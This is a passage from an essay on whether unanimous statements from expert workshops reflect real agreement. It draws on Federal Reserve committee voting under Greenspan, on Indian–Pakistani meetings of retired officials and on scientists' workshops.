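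Even in those years, 27 of the 48 voiced disagreements came from members who then voted for Greenspan's proposal. Meade suggests that a member might think a small difference wasn't worth a formal dissent, want to protect the institution, or feel that the chairman deserved support because he had to defend the decision in Congress. Participants in a workshop can have similar reasons to sign. A unanimous text is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed, even when they could speak freely beforehand. This is the safest conclusion to draw from the Federal Reserve's experience, because it doesn't depend on what caused the changes after 1993.

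The committee also had an unusually powerful chairman. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) finds that the chair's preferred change in interest rates has historically passed almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. Some of the apparent conformity may just be deference to Greenspan. Few workshops have anyone with that much authority, but a pen-holder who presents the first draft has the advantage Greenspan had when he opened the policy discussion with his own proposal.

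The committee differs from workshops between adversaries mainly in who judges the participants. Its members were colleagues who mostly had to impress the same investors, politicians and economists, who could mistake disagreement for incompetence. A retired Indian general who meets Pakistanis has to worry that other Indians may see any agreement as treason. Publicity would probably push him towards the official Indian position and away from the Pakistanis. Scientists at IDAIS may be more like the central bankers, because many of them care about the opinion of the same international profession.

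None of these studies directly tests how publicity affects expert workshops. They make it likely that experts adjust what they say to the people who will judge them, even when transcripts are published only after five years, as at the Federal Reserve. Newcomers there became more cautious than veterans, which suggests that junior researchers at a workshop will fall silent sooner than retired officials. But the Siachen affair shows that retired officials still have reputations to lose.
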